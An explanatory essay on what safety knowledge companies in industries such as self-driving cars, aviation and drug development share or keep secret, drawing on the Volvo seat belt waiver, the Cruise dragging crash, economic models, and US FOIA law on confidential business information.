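# Public and private AI safety knowledge: deciding what should be shared in safety-critical industries

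## What safety knowledge is and who might receive it

Safety knowledge is anything people learn about how a system can cause harm and how to prevent it, from the facts of an accident to test methods and repairs. In aviation, nuclear power, self-driving cars and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), most of it reaches the companies that build or run the systems first, because they hold the logs and employ the engineers who can read them. Sharing some of what they learn would prevent injuries elsewhere, because a rival's product may have the same weakness and a regulator may be about to license it. Companies publish some of this knowledge, report some because the law requires it, and keep the rest private, sometimes for good reasons. Arguments about what belongs in each group go wrong early when people use "safety information" for things as different as a crash date, a video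 and a trained neural network.

### The seat belt patent

People who want companies to share more safety knowledge often point to the seat belt. The Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a three-point belt that restrains both the chest and the hips. Volvo put it in production cars in 1959 and let every other carmaker use the design for free. In their Cornell interview study *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ask how crash data from self-driving cars could become a public good in the way that seat belts became standard equipment.

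The comparison is limited because Volvo gave up a right to exclude its rivals but did not tell them a secret. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* describes the company as "waiving its patent rights". A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Calloway's *Volvo Patented the Three-Point Seat Belt in 1959* dates the US patent on Bohlin's belt to July 1962, and from then on anybody could read it. Before that, anybody could buy a Volvo and look at the belt. But if a company has an unpublished account of why its car misread a collision, rivals who have never seen the account cannot use it, even if the company promises not to sue them.

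Volvo did share unpublished knowledge at other times. In 1967 Bohlin presented an analysis of 28,000 accidents, which estimated that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by up to 75 percent. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, that paper helped bring about the American requirement for three-point belts in front seats. In 2019 Volvo Cars opened a digital library of its safety research to the whole industry. Volvo had also received knowledge from others. In the 1950s, engineers at the Swedish power company Vattenfall, worried about accidents among staff who drove for work, ran crash tests and dropped cars with dummies inside from a crane. Vattenfall maintains that Volvo based its belt on their results. Vattenfall has an interest in claiming credit, but the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* also records that examiners doubted the patent's novelty because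 another three-point belt already existed.

The number of lives saved is uncertain. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the three-point seat belt with saving at least a million. Volvo Cars goes further, attributing more than a million to the patent waiver. Neither company explains how it reached its figure, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office, citing Volvo's calculations, says "hundreds of thousands".

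For seat belts in general, a million lives saved worldwide is believable. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, estimates that they saved 374,276 lives in the United States alone between 1975 and 2017. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, puts the figure for 2017 at 14,955 in *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019). Such estimates start from how much a belt reduces the risk of death. NHTSA's figure is 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars, so 55 deaths among belted occupants of those seats imply that about 100 would have died without belts, and that belts saved 45.

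None of these figures isolates the effect of the waiver. Without it, other carmakers might have bought licences or fitted a different belt, and the US patent would have expired in 1979 anyway. Much also depended on whether people wore the belt. In Germany, the wearing rate rose from around 60 to over 90 percent only after fines began in 1984, according to the German Patent and Trade Mark Office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. The waiver probably saved lives, though likely far fewer than a million.

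### Six kinds of knowledge from one crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. The crash produced at least six kinds of knowledge.

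The simplest safety knowledge is the facts of the event: what happened, in what order, and who got hurt. People can understand these facts without engineering training and state them without access to the software. Cruise still failed to share them in full. Fortune (2024) reported, based on documents reviewed by Bloomberg News, that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. NHTSA later announced a consent order, a settlement with penalties, because two of Cruise's crash reports left out what the car did after the impact.

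The failure mode is how the system went wrong, described generally enough to apply to other cases. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The error came afterwards, when the woman had dropped out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software mistook a frontal impact for a side collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system was programmed to clear the lane after certain kinds of collision. This failure mode applies beyond the San Francisco incident to any vehicle that chooses its next move from a guess about what it has just hit.

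An engineer who knows a failure mode can often work out the third kind of knowledge, the test that would reveal the fault. Cruise told NHTSA that the problem could arise when the car had struck someone lying or crouching close to the road surface ahead of it. Another company could stage that in simulation or with a dummy on a closed track. A second vehicle would knock a pedestrian into the car's lane, the pedestrian would end up below the sensors' view, and the car would pass the test if it stayed where it stopped. A full test method would also specify speeds, body positions, the number of variations and the threshold for a pass, and working those out costs money.

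The fix also exists at two levels of detail, a short description and the code itself. The description is that updated cars "will now remain stationary in similar cases" (Fortune, 2023). Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and delivered the code as a wireless software update. The code must distinguish these cases from crashes after which the car should pull over, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to reduce danger and disruption, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*. A competitor can use the description straight away but might get little from the code, which Cruise wrote for its own sensors and vehicles.

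The fifth kind is raw sensor data, meaning the video, lidar returns and logs that the car recorded. Researchers usually use "safety-critical data" to mean these recordings together with similar records of near-crashes and other dangerous events. Such records let outsiders check the company's account, but they can also show bystanders' faces and number plates. A company that hands over data still needs to state the facts. Cruise shared a video with NHTSA the day after the crash, according to Fortune, but two of its written reports to the agency omitted the dragging.

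The last kind is the system's design: the trained models, the decision rules, the code, and the tools engineers use to improve them. In its recall, Cruise named a "Collision Detection Subsystem". A rival can learn from the name that such a component exists, but almost nothing about how to build one. Raw data can reveal more of the design than a name does. Sandhaus and colleagues point out that a company's choice of what to record and label reflects how its models work.

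Cruise has already divided its disclosures this way. In January 2024, it published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's full report on the company's dealings with regulators, but released Exponent's engineering analysis with redactions.

### Public goods, club goods and trade secrets

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether people can be kept from using them (excludability). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rivalrous and non-excludable. National defence is the standard example. A club good is also non-rivalrous, but its owners can exclude people, as a cinema does when it shows a film.

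Safety knowledge is non-rivalrous, meaning that one company's use of it doesn't reduce its safety benefit to another. If ten carmakers learn that a car should stay put when a person may be underneath it, Cruise might lose its lead over the other nine, but its own cars will stay put just as reliably as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that whether a good is excludable, meaning that others can be kept from using it, can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were once open to anybody with a receiver, but broadcasters can now restrict access. Anyone who buys a car can examine the design of its seat belts, but a company can keep the software in its fleet secret from rivals for years. Knowledge can also change category suddenly. Cruise's description of its failure mode was excludable while it was only in the company's files, and became a public good once NHTSA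 posted the recall documents. If Cruise had shared it only with a closed group of carmakers, it would have been a club good.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information whose owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and which has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The law forbids theft, bribery and breach of a duty of confidence, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A patent holder publishes the invention but can still stop people from using it. Secrets are also hard to keep. Archibugi and Filippetti observe in *Knowledge as Global Public Good* that those who generate knowledge seldom manage to keep its benefits to themselves. But even a temporary secret about a safety fault can matter, because other companies' cars stay on the road in the meantime.

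People defend exclusion because public goods can go unfunded when everyone can benefit without paying. The encyclopedia's two-person example can be adapted to two carmakers considering a safety study that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays for it alone and the other reads the results, the payer loses 50 and the reader gains 100. Each company does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither commissions a study worth 200 in total. A company that can keep its findings private has more reason to pay for them, but other companies then go without knowledge they could have used at almost no extra cost.

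### Four audiences

Safety knowledge can be sorted into four tiers by who may receive it: the public, competitors, regulators, or nobody outside the company.

The public includes victims, journalists and academic researchers, but also every competitor and anyone looking for a way to cause harm. A company cannot publish something for researchers and hide it from the rest.

Competitors can often act on a failure mode fastest because they have similar machines on the road. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of an international meeting of AI scientists, holds that certain safety advances give little competitive edge while serving a common interest, and cites how Boeing and Airbus collaborate on safety information and standards. Companies may disagree about which advances fit that description.

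Regulators have powers that the other audiences lack. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. To use such powers well, regulators need enough detail to test a company's account, which may include logs they have no reason to publish. In the United States, material that a company gives an agency and asks it not to release is usually called confidential business information (CBI).

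The company-only tier is rarely one company in practice. Contractors such as Exponent see inside it on terms that the company sets.

Dividing safety knowledge only into public and private treats regulators and competitors the same as the general public. A company can then go from deciding that information is too sensitive to publish to withholding it from everyone outside the company. These recipients also can't be ranked from least to most trusted. A carmaker might give a regulator logs that it would never show a rival, and might tell a rival in confidence about an embarrassing near-crash that it would hesitate to describe to an agency with the power to fine it.

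Trust varies even within one tier. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, should tell their counterparts abroad. It proposes sharing some information by default, judging some case by case, and reserving some for strongly trusting relationships. It weighs the risks of leaking what models can do and of damaging the institutes' relations with AI companies. Another advantage of narrow sharing over publication is that a company can widen access later, whereas nobody can take back a published document.

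### Whether a company ought to share

"Public good" has an everyday meaning, something that benefits everyone, as well as its economic one, and writers mix the two. A commentary from Columbia Business School calls knowledge a public good in both senses, because an extra user costs nothing and more knowledge can improve well-being. Much safety knowledge fits both senses, but some fits only the economic one. For example, instructions for defeating a safety system are as non-rivalrous as instructions for building one, but that does not mean anyone should publish them.

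A company's ability to keep something secret also does not show that it is entitled to do so. Cruise, for a time, kept the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, even though the law required Cruise to include it.

Deciding whether to share safety knowledge would be morally easy if everyone gained from it. Brookings' *Public-Private Knowledge Sharing to Improve Road Safety*, written after a 2017 workshop, describes "near perfect alignment" between public and private objectives on road safety. That is plausible for a delivery firm or an insurer, which profits from safer streets whoever makes them safer. But a company that sells self-driving rides may be counting on being safer than its rivals, so it may lose by sharing. Economists' Kaldor-Hicks test allows for such losses, counting a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains. The test doesn't require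 them to pay that compensation, however, so the losers may still end up worse off.

Scholars disagree about how much compulsion such gains can justify. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe objects that a benefit to others does not by itself justify forcing anyone to pay for it, and a company ordered to give away costly research could make the same complaint. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that society should provide some goods, such as roads, parks and schools, to everyone on public principles, outside the market, where people protect themselves mainly by switching to another seller. The woman in San Francisco was not Cruise's customer, so she could not protect herself that way. That is a strong reason to give people in her position the facts of a crash and the failure mode behind it, but a much weaker reason to give them the source code.

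## Why companies treat safety knowledge as their own

The law required Cruise to report that its car had dragged a woman, but Cruise left this out of its report. Companies also hold a great deal of safety knowledge that no law requires them to report. Their motives for keeping it secret range from recovering research costs to avoiding blame, and some deserve more sympathy than others.

### Twelve interviews

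The most direct evidence on these motives comes from the Cornell interview study. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked for traditional vehicle manufacturers or a supplier, and six worked in specialised automated driving, including one university professor. The researchers asked how participants handled records of crashes and near-crashes, what they thought about sharing them, and how they would like to work instead. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

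Because companies wanted to protect their intellectual property, the researchers found it hard to recruit openly and went through their own professional networks. They acknowledge that this may have favoured people unusually willing to discuss proprietary practices. The sample also reflects a Western viewpoint, and nobody watched the participants at work to check their accounts. Twelve people can show which reasons exist inside the industry, but not how common each one is. None of the twelve had a legal role, so they may have underrated obstacles that a company's lawyers would raise.

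### What crash data gives away

The interviewees worried most that crash data would show rivals how their company designs its cars. They described four kinds of design knowledge a competitor could extract from the data.

The autonomous vehicle industry has no agreed list of safety-critical events, so each company defines safety for itself by drawing up its own. Its choices about when and where to record data reveal which situations it considers dangerous. A computer vision engineer said that his team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist is likely to end up there after a serious collision. A rival that had not thought to look for this could learn something from the label alone. Cruise's software failed in such a situation, after a pedestrian ended up on the road.

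Crash data also contains traces of the company's models and other machine-learning infrastructure, and it can show how the sensors work. A research engineer at a vehicle manufacturer said that much of his company's data came from prototypes, sensors and software that had never reached production, and that it could not share those datasets. At another firm, software automatically sorted crashes by type. An outsider who saw the categories in such a system would learn what the engineers are trying to improve.

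The data also shows failure modes. An engineering manager described reviewing the images her company's model had got wrong, working out why, adding more images of those situations to the training set, then retraining and testing the model again. A dataset built this way is close to a list of the car's weaknesses, including those engineers have not yet fixed.

Interviewees' remaining worry was liability. They felt that owning more data made a company more responsible for making its vehicles safer. Recordings can also show that a human driver was looking at a phone or breaking the law, which raises the question of who should be held responsible for the crash. If companies released such recordings, customers might stop letting them collect recordings at all.

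These worries don't deserve equal weight. A company that hides its sensor layout or training process is protecting something it paid to develop, and sharing it would do little for other companies' passengers. Failure modes are a harder case, because they embarrass the company and are also what rivals and regulators most need to know. The worry about liability has little to do with the cost of research. If a company holds back a recording because it shows who caused a crash, it may save itself money, but only by making the injured person's case harder to prove. Still, companies do fear lawsuits, and they will probably submit reports with little detail if a reporting rule doesn't account for that.

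### Privacy, volume and labels

Earlier research often blamed privacy law and the size of the files for the lack of sharing. The interviewees recognised both problems but thought companies could overcome them. Most already blurred the faces of people on the road, and some used stronger methods that allow computation on data without exposing individuals. To deal with volume, companies kept less data, summarised it or processed it locally. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be only an excuse for not sharing.

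Blurring faces may not solve the privacy problem. It does little for a crash victim whose name and street have appeared in the local newspaper, and the engineers who do the blurring don't usually decide whether it satisfies the law. But companies already handle faces and large files for their own purposes, so privacy and file size alone can't explain why they share so little with others.

The interviewees accepted that sharing would help. One research scientist complained that the San Francisco Bay Area was full of autonomous cars that "collect the same data over and over".

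They guarded their own work on the data most closely. A fleet records far more footage than anyone can watch, and the dangerous moments are not labeled. A data scientist gave the example of takeover failures, in which a driver does not take back control when the car signals. Studying them requires first deciding what counts as a failure and then labeling the examples. An infrastructure manager said he could not simply search for the 20 situations that had been hardest for a vehicle to handle, because the recordings came in so many different structures.

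Companies spend heavily on this work. One stopped outsourcing its labelling and built a US department of 600 to 700 people to do it. Others bought tools, hired contractors or acquired start-ups. Many interviewees said that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it. If they are right, a company that gives away a well-labelled collection of near-crashes also gives away the labour that went into it and a good part of the solution.

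Companies also withhold data whose value they have not yet worked out. Teams return to the same recordings repeatedly, and they would rather not give a dataset to a competitor until they know what they can learn from it.

Many interviewees believed that their own company led the field in some respect. They could all be right, because they claimed different strengths, such as labelling, simulated data, or rules for what the cars should record. Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, reports that Sandhaus had expected the companies to have much more in common. If each company knows something different, the industry loses more when companies don't share what they know than if they all knew the same things. Yet none of the interviewees reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles.

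### A model with six firms

A simple model shows how a company can lose by sharing even when the industry would gain. Suppose six firms run similar vehicles, and each can look for a hazard the others have not found. Finding one costs 4. Each firm that knows about the hazard avoids harm worth 3 to itself. A finder that keeps the hazard secret also gains a competitive edge worth 2, perhaps because customers notice that its cars crash less often.

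| What the firm does | Cost of finding | Harm avoided | Edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a hazard and keeps it secret | −4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Finds a hazard, must share it, receives nothing | −4 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Finds and shares a hazard, receives five others | −4 | +18 | 0 | +14 |
| Finds nothing, receives five hazards | 0 | +15 | 0 | +15 |

If a firm expects forced one-way sharing to leave it at −1, it will not search for the hazard, and the other five firms will gain nothing. If the discovery already exists, forced sharing makes the six firms 14 better off in total, because the finder ends up at −1 and the other five gain 3 each.

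If all six firms find a different hazard and share it, each gets 14, rather than the 1 it would get from secrecy. But a firm that receives the others' discoveries without searching gets 15, because it saves the 4 it would have spent on searching and misses only the 3 from its own discovery. Every firm has this incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody searches and they all get 0.

A pool that admits only contributors removes the fourth row of the table. A firm that contributes nothing receives nothing, so its best alternative to joining is to find a hazard and keep it secret, for a payoff of 1 instead of the 14 it would get in the pool. The pool can start with only two members, since each gets 6 − 4 = 2, which is still better than secrecy. The firms have made the knowledge what economists call a club good. Pedestrians also benefit from the safer cars, without reading the reports.

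This arrangement could fail among real firms. A member might collect 15 again by contributing a hazard that cost it nothing to find and helps nobody, so someone has to judge the quality of contributions. The strongest firm may also have the least to gain. If a market leader already knows four of the five hazards that the others bring, joining gives it 2, only slightly more than secrecy. If it knows all five, joining leaves it at −1, so it will stay out and the industry will lose the contributions of the firm that knows most.

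Compulsory disclosure discourages firms from looking for a hazard only when the search costs between 3 and 5. A firm that finds a hazard earns 5 minus the cost of the search if it can keep the result secret, and 3 minus the cost if it must publish. If the search costs less than 3, firms will do it even if they have to publish. If it costs between 3 and 5, they will do it only if they can keep the result secret. Above 5, no firm will search alone, even though finding a hazard that matters to all six is worth up to 18 to them together, so these searches need pooled or public money.

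### Why the facts of a crash are different

The incentive argument for secrecy depends on someone having to invest to get the knowledge. No such investment is needed to discover a crash, such as when a car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian. In the model, the cost of finding a crash is zero, so a firm still gains 3 if it must report the crash, compared with 5 if it can keep quiet. It would rather keep quiet, but a reporting rule gives it no reason to learn about fewer crashes.

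The interviewees' account of their work suggests an objection to making companies publish safety events, since somebody has to pay to find those events in unlabelled data. The objection is a good one for near-crashes. A car that brakes for a child and stops in time leaves no wreck or police report, only a few seconds of video in an enormous archive. If a company had to publish every near-crash it found, it could save money and avoid embarrassment by looking for fewer.

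The objection is much weaker for a crash that injures someone. Passengers, police officers and the injured person all notice it, and the company has to investigate for its insurers and lawyers anyway. "Safety-critical data" covers both these crashes and near-crashes, so a single disclosure rule is likely to be too weak for crashes or too burdensome for near-crashes. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every fleet to run the same search, for example by defining a near-crash partly by how hard the car braked. Companies could not then report fewer near-crashes by searching less, though the rule would miss events that only skilled labelling picks up.

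Explaining a crash costs more than stating what happened. Cruise could see from its own video that the car had dragged the woman, but it hired engineers at Exponent to work out why. Cruise needed the explanation to repair its fleet and regain regulators' trust, so it would very probably have paid for the work even if it had known that every rival would read the result. In the model, this discovery costs less than it is worth to the finder alone. The same is probably true of many investigations of serious crashes, so companies have a weak case when they claim they would stop investigating if they had to publish the failure mode.

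### Why companies can't easily sell a lesson

Safety lessons are hard to sell, even when they are worth a lot to other firms. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth to them until they know it, and once they know it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

The paradox is severe for failure modes because they can be described so briefly. Suppose Cruise had tried to sell rivals the lesson that a car can misread a frontal collision and then drive off with the person underneath. An engineer who heard this in a sales meeting could have started testing for the problem that afternoon. If Cruise had said only that it knew something important about pedestrians, the buyer could not have told whether it already had a fix. By making the offer, Cruise would also have admitted that its own cars had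 a dangerous fault.

A labelled dataset is easier to sell, because a buyer who has inspected a hundred clips still needs the other hundred thousand. Cruise could not have patented its lesson, because the fact that a car fails in some situation is not an invention. Confidentiality agreements help when both sides sign before the seller discloses anything, but buyers may refuse for fear that the seller will later accuse them of stealing something they were already working on.

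Contributor-only pools avoid the paradox by not pricing individual lessons. Members agree to share before they know what the others will contribute, and each judges the arrangement by what it receives over the years, so one disappointing report matters less than it would in a single sale. Some interviewees in the Cornell study also hoped for technical ways to learn from one another's data without handing it over.

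### Whether competitors learn from one another's failures

In the model, every firm gets the full benefit of knowing about a hazard as soon as it hears of it. Some of the best evidence on whether real companies make such good use of rivals' failures comes from drug development. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014, each developing one drug for one disease. All were in phase II trials, typically the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. He asked whether a company became more likely to abandon its project in the two quarters after a rival disclosed that it had dropped one. He compared such projects with others of the same age and for the same disease whose developers had received no such news recently.

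When a competitor abandoned a drug for the same disease that worked through the same biological mechanism, companies dropped their own projects at a rate 109 percent higher than usual. The average project had a 1.2 percent chance of ending in any quarter, so an increase of that size would raise it to about 2.5 percent. If the abandoned drug shared the mechanism but was for a different disease, the increase was 17 percent. News about a drug for the same disease that worked in a different way made no measurable difference on average. The companies therefore seem to have been learning about the technology, since they would have kept going if they were simply reacting to having one fewer competitor.

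Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger found no significant rise in abandoned projects before the rival's announcement, which suggests that companies were reacting to the news. Further checks on projects less likely to have failed independently supported this conclusion. In some cases, the companies explained why they stopped. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers gave up three trials and cited the emerging evidence on the same mechanism.

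The timing suggests that rivals did not need the underlying data. They responded most strongly within six months of the announcement, whereas companies may publish detailed results years later or never. Rivals apparently learned most from the news that a drug had failed, which they could combine with public registers showing what the drug was and which disease it was for. An equivalent for self-driving cars would be a description of the failure mode, with enough context for other companies to tell whether their vehicles might share it.

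Krieger's results are also relevant to the fear that disclosure discourages research. Companies with many rivals working on the same mechanism appeared more willing to test risky drugs, perhaps because they expected to learn early if the idea was bad and could then limit their losses. He roughly estimates that learning from rivals redirected more than two billion dollars of research spending.

However, this does not measure safety, because Krieger counted abandoned projects, and some of those drugs might have worked. Drug companies also have strong patents, so they can announce a failure without losing control of the compound. A self-driving company that relies mainly on secrecy has more to lose from an equally frank announcement.

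Studies of aviation can measure safety more directly. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and less serious incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. It treated a fall in an airline's rate of these events as learning, after allowing for other influences. Generalist airlines, which have broader operations, learned from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. Specialists learned mainly from their own errors, and learned more when those errors had varied causes. A shared lesson may therefore help one company much more than another, even in the same industry under the same regulator.

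An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of a lesson that outsiders would have struggled to learn. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the ice removed from the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on departing on time had contributed to both. Another airline reading short summaries would have learned about ice and engine covers but probably missed the pressure to depart on time.

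Companies also ignore lessons that are available to them. Investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. Airlines that change may be responding more to pressure than to what they have read. *No Firm Is an Island* describes how industry-wide actors draw their own lessons from a serious failure and press individual companies to adopt them. Aviation's good safety record is therefore evidence for sharing combined with pressure, and it is hard to say how much sharing would achieve alone.

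Research on rocket launches is a reason to be wary of letting companies judge which events are worth reporting. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets, satellites and shuttles, and found that they learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons for longer, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Desai compared two space shuttle flights. On the first, insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation later broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed, its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* similarly concludes that biotech companies pay too little attention to their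 less conspicuous failures. Neither finding proves that a rival would have taken the warning more seriously, but a company that records a near-miss as a success is unlikely to tell others about it.

### Whether testing on public roads creates a debt

A company might owe the public some of its safety knowledge even if it loses an advantage by sharing it. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue that companies that test self-driving cars on public streets are experimenting on everyone the cars encounter. Wendy Ju, a co-author, also worked on the Cornell interviews. The argument draws on the Belmont Report, which set out the ethical principles behind American rules on research with human participants. Those rules don't directly bind most self-driving companies, because the federal government doesn't fund their tests, but Goedicke and colleagues think the principles apply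 to any research that puts people at risk.

The first principle, respect for persons, usually requires informed consent. A passenger can consent before getting into a test car, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it cannot. Emergency medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients. American rules allow some emergency research without individual consent if, among other safeguards, the researchers consult the community and publish enough information about the results. Goedicke and colleagues think that public authorities can give comparable consent to road tests, but only if companies tell them enough to make an informed decision.

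The principle of beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low. A road situation that is dangerous for one company's car may be dangerous for another's, so a company that conceals it makes its competitors' tests riskier than they need to be. Medical device makers already have to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports where competitors can read them. The principle of justice requires a fair distribution of burdens and benefits. People near the test cars now bear the risk, while the companies get most of the knowledge. Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share data on their test driving through a trusted body, with more detail about crashes, near-crashes and disengagements, when the automated system hands over control of the driving or loses it.

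A company's best reply would be that public roads are open to business, and that nobody asks delivery firms or learner drivers, who also impose risks on strangers, to publish their records in return. The company has permission to test and must pay for the injuries it causes. It might add that it will give the public safer cars in return, which it can develop only if investors expect to profit from what it learns. It could also argue that the main users of any detailed data it published would be its competitors, to whom it owes nothing, even if it owes something to pedestrians.

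The comparison with other drivers is limited. Unlike a learner driver's mistake, a fault in a self-driving system can repeat across a whole fleet, and the company tests its cars on the road partly to collect knowledge that it will later sell. Safer cars in the future also do little to compensate someone injured by a test car today. Goedicke and colleagues make this point when they describe sharing as a way to deliver the benefits sooner.

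The company's argument is stronger when it distinguishes what it owes pedestrians from what it owes competitors. A duty to the people at risk can justify telling them what happened in a crash and telling the authorities enough to decide whether testing should continue. It doesn't justify handing over the labelling tools or the trained models, which would do little for a pedestrian. The duty does extend to failure modes, because the same pedestrian may encounter another company's car, which will be safer if its makers know about the fault. The company could meet this obligation by telling its competitors in confidence.

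The research argument fits test vehicles best. Once a robotaxi service carries paying passengers, it looks more like an ordinary product, and the company can say the experiment is over. But pedestrians still haven't agreed to anything, and the company is still learning from them if it uses the cars' recordings to improve its software.

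## When the law protects safety information as a business secret

When a company reports a fault to a US federal regulator, others may be able to read the report. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone, including a competitor, can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency got from someone outside the government and that is "privileged or confidential". Federal judges in Washington define "trade secret" narrowly for this purpose, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, so most disputes are about the word "confidential". Since 2019, companies have found it much easier to show that their information is confidential.

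### The 737 MAX documents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane and reviewed the crashes for twenty months. It traced most of the causes to MCAS, software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one wrong sensor reading. FlyersRights, a passenger group, asked for the documents the FAA was using to decide whether the plane could fly again. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) shows how such a request proceeds.

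By then, Boeing had submitted design details, test data and its own methods of showing that the plane met FAA rules. Companies normally mark such material as confidential business information, as they do with parts of self-driving crash reports. The mark is only a request, and the agency has to decide for itself whether the material is confidential.

The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents. Agencies usually ask the company for its views before releasing anything, and Boeing objected. One of its paralegals declared that even a table of contents would give readers "a roadmap" to the company's methods. FAA specialists accepted the vast majority of the objections. Where they disagreed, Boeing dropped its objections and the FAA released the material.

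To decide whether information is confidential, agencies follow the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*. They first ask whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it doesn't, Exemption 4 doesn't apply. If it does, they ask whether the government promised, openly or by implication, to keep the information private. If it did, the information is confidential. If there was no promise, they ask whether the government indicated that it would publish the information. If it did, the information normally isn't confidential. If the agency said nothing either way, it can keep the information secret.

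FAA policy barred staff from releasing an applicant's proprietary data without written permission, so Boeing had a strong case. FlyersRights replied that the head of the FAA had promised Congress transparency and that Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court applied a standard that FlyersRights itself had proposed, which required an explicit statement that the FAA would disclose the information, and found these promises too general to meet it.

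An agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. The FAA argued that finer redaction would leave only meaningless sentence fragments. It also withheld some of its own comments because they revealed what Boeing had told it, and the court allowed this.

A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal to a judge. FlyersRights lost at trial and again on appeal. The trial court held that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Under that reading, a judge doesn't consider how many people the information might protect.

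Companies can also sue to stop a release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that the Act covers at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4. An agency therefore usually can't publish a confidential safety report unless another law or regulation allows it.

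Boeing's claim had some merit, because a rival such as Airbus could have used details of how Boeing designs and certifies its planes. But Boeing had misled the FAA about MCAS before the crashes, so passengers had good reason to want someone outside the FAA to check the repair. Six aviation safety experts filed a brief supporting FlyersRights.

### From competitive harm to customary secrecy

Companies once had to show more to keep information confidential. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that business information was confidential only if releasing it was likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. Courts generally looked for harm from rivals using the information, so embarrassment over a published fault was not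 enough.

A major exception came from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects candid accounts of problems from plant employees. INPO voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports.

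In the litigation that followed, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the trial court ruled for the NRC twice. Each time, an appeals panel wanted better evidence that publication would impair the information the NRC received. The full D.C. Circuit then changed the rule in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). The majority held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public, so the NRC no longer had to prove that it would get fewer or worse reports. Information that companies were required to submit stayed under the 1974 test.

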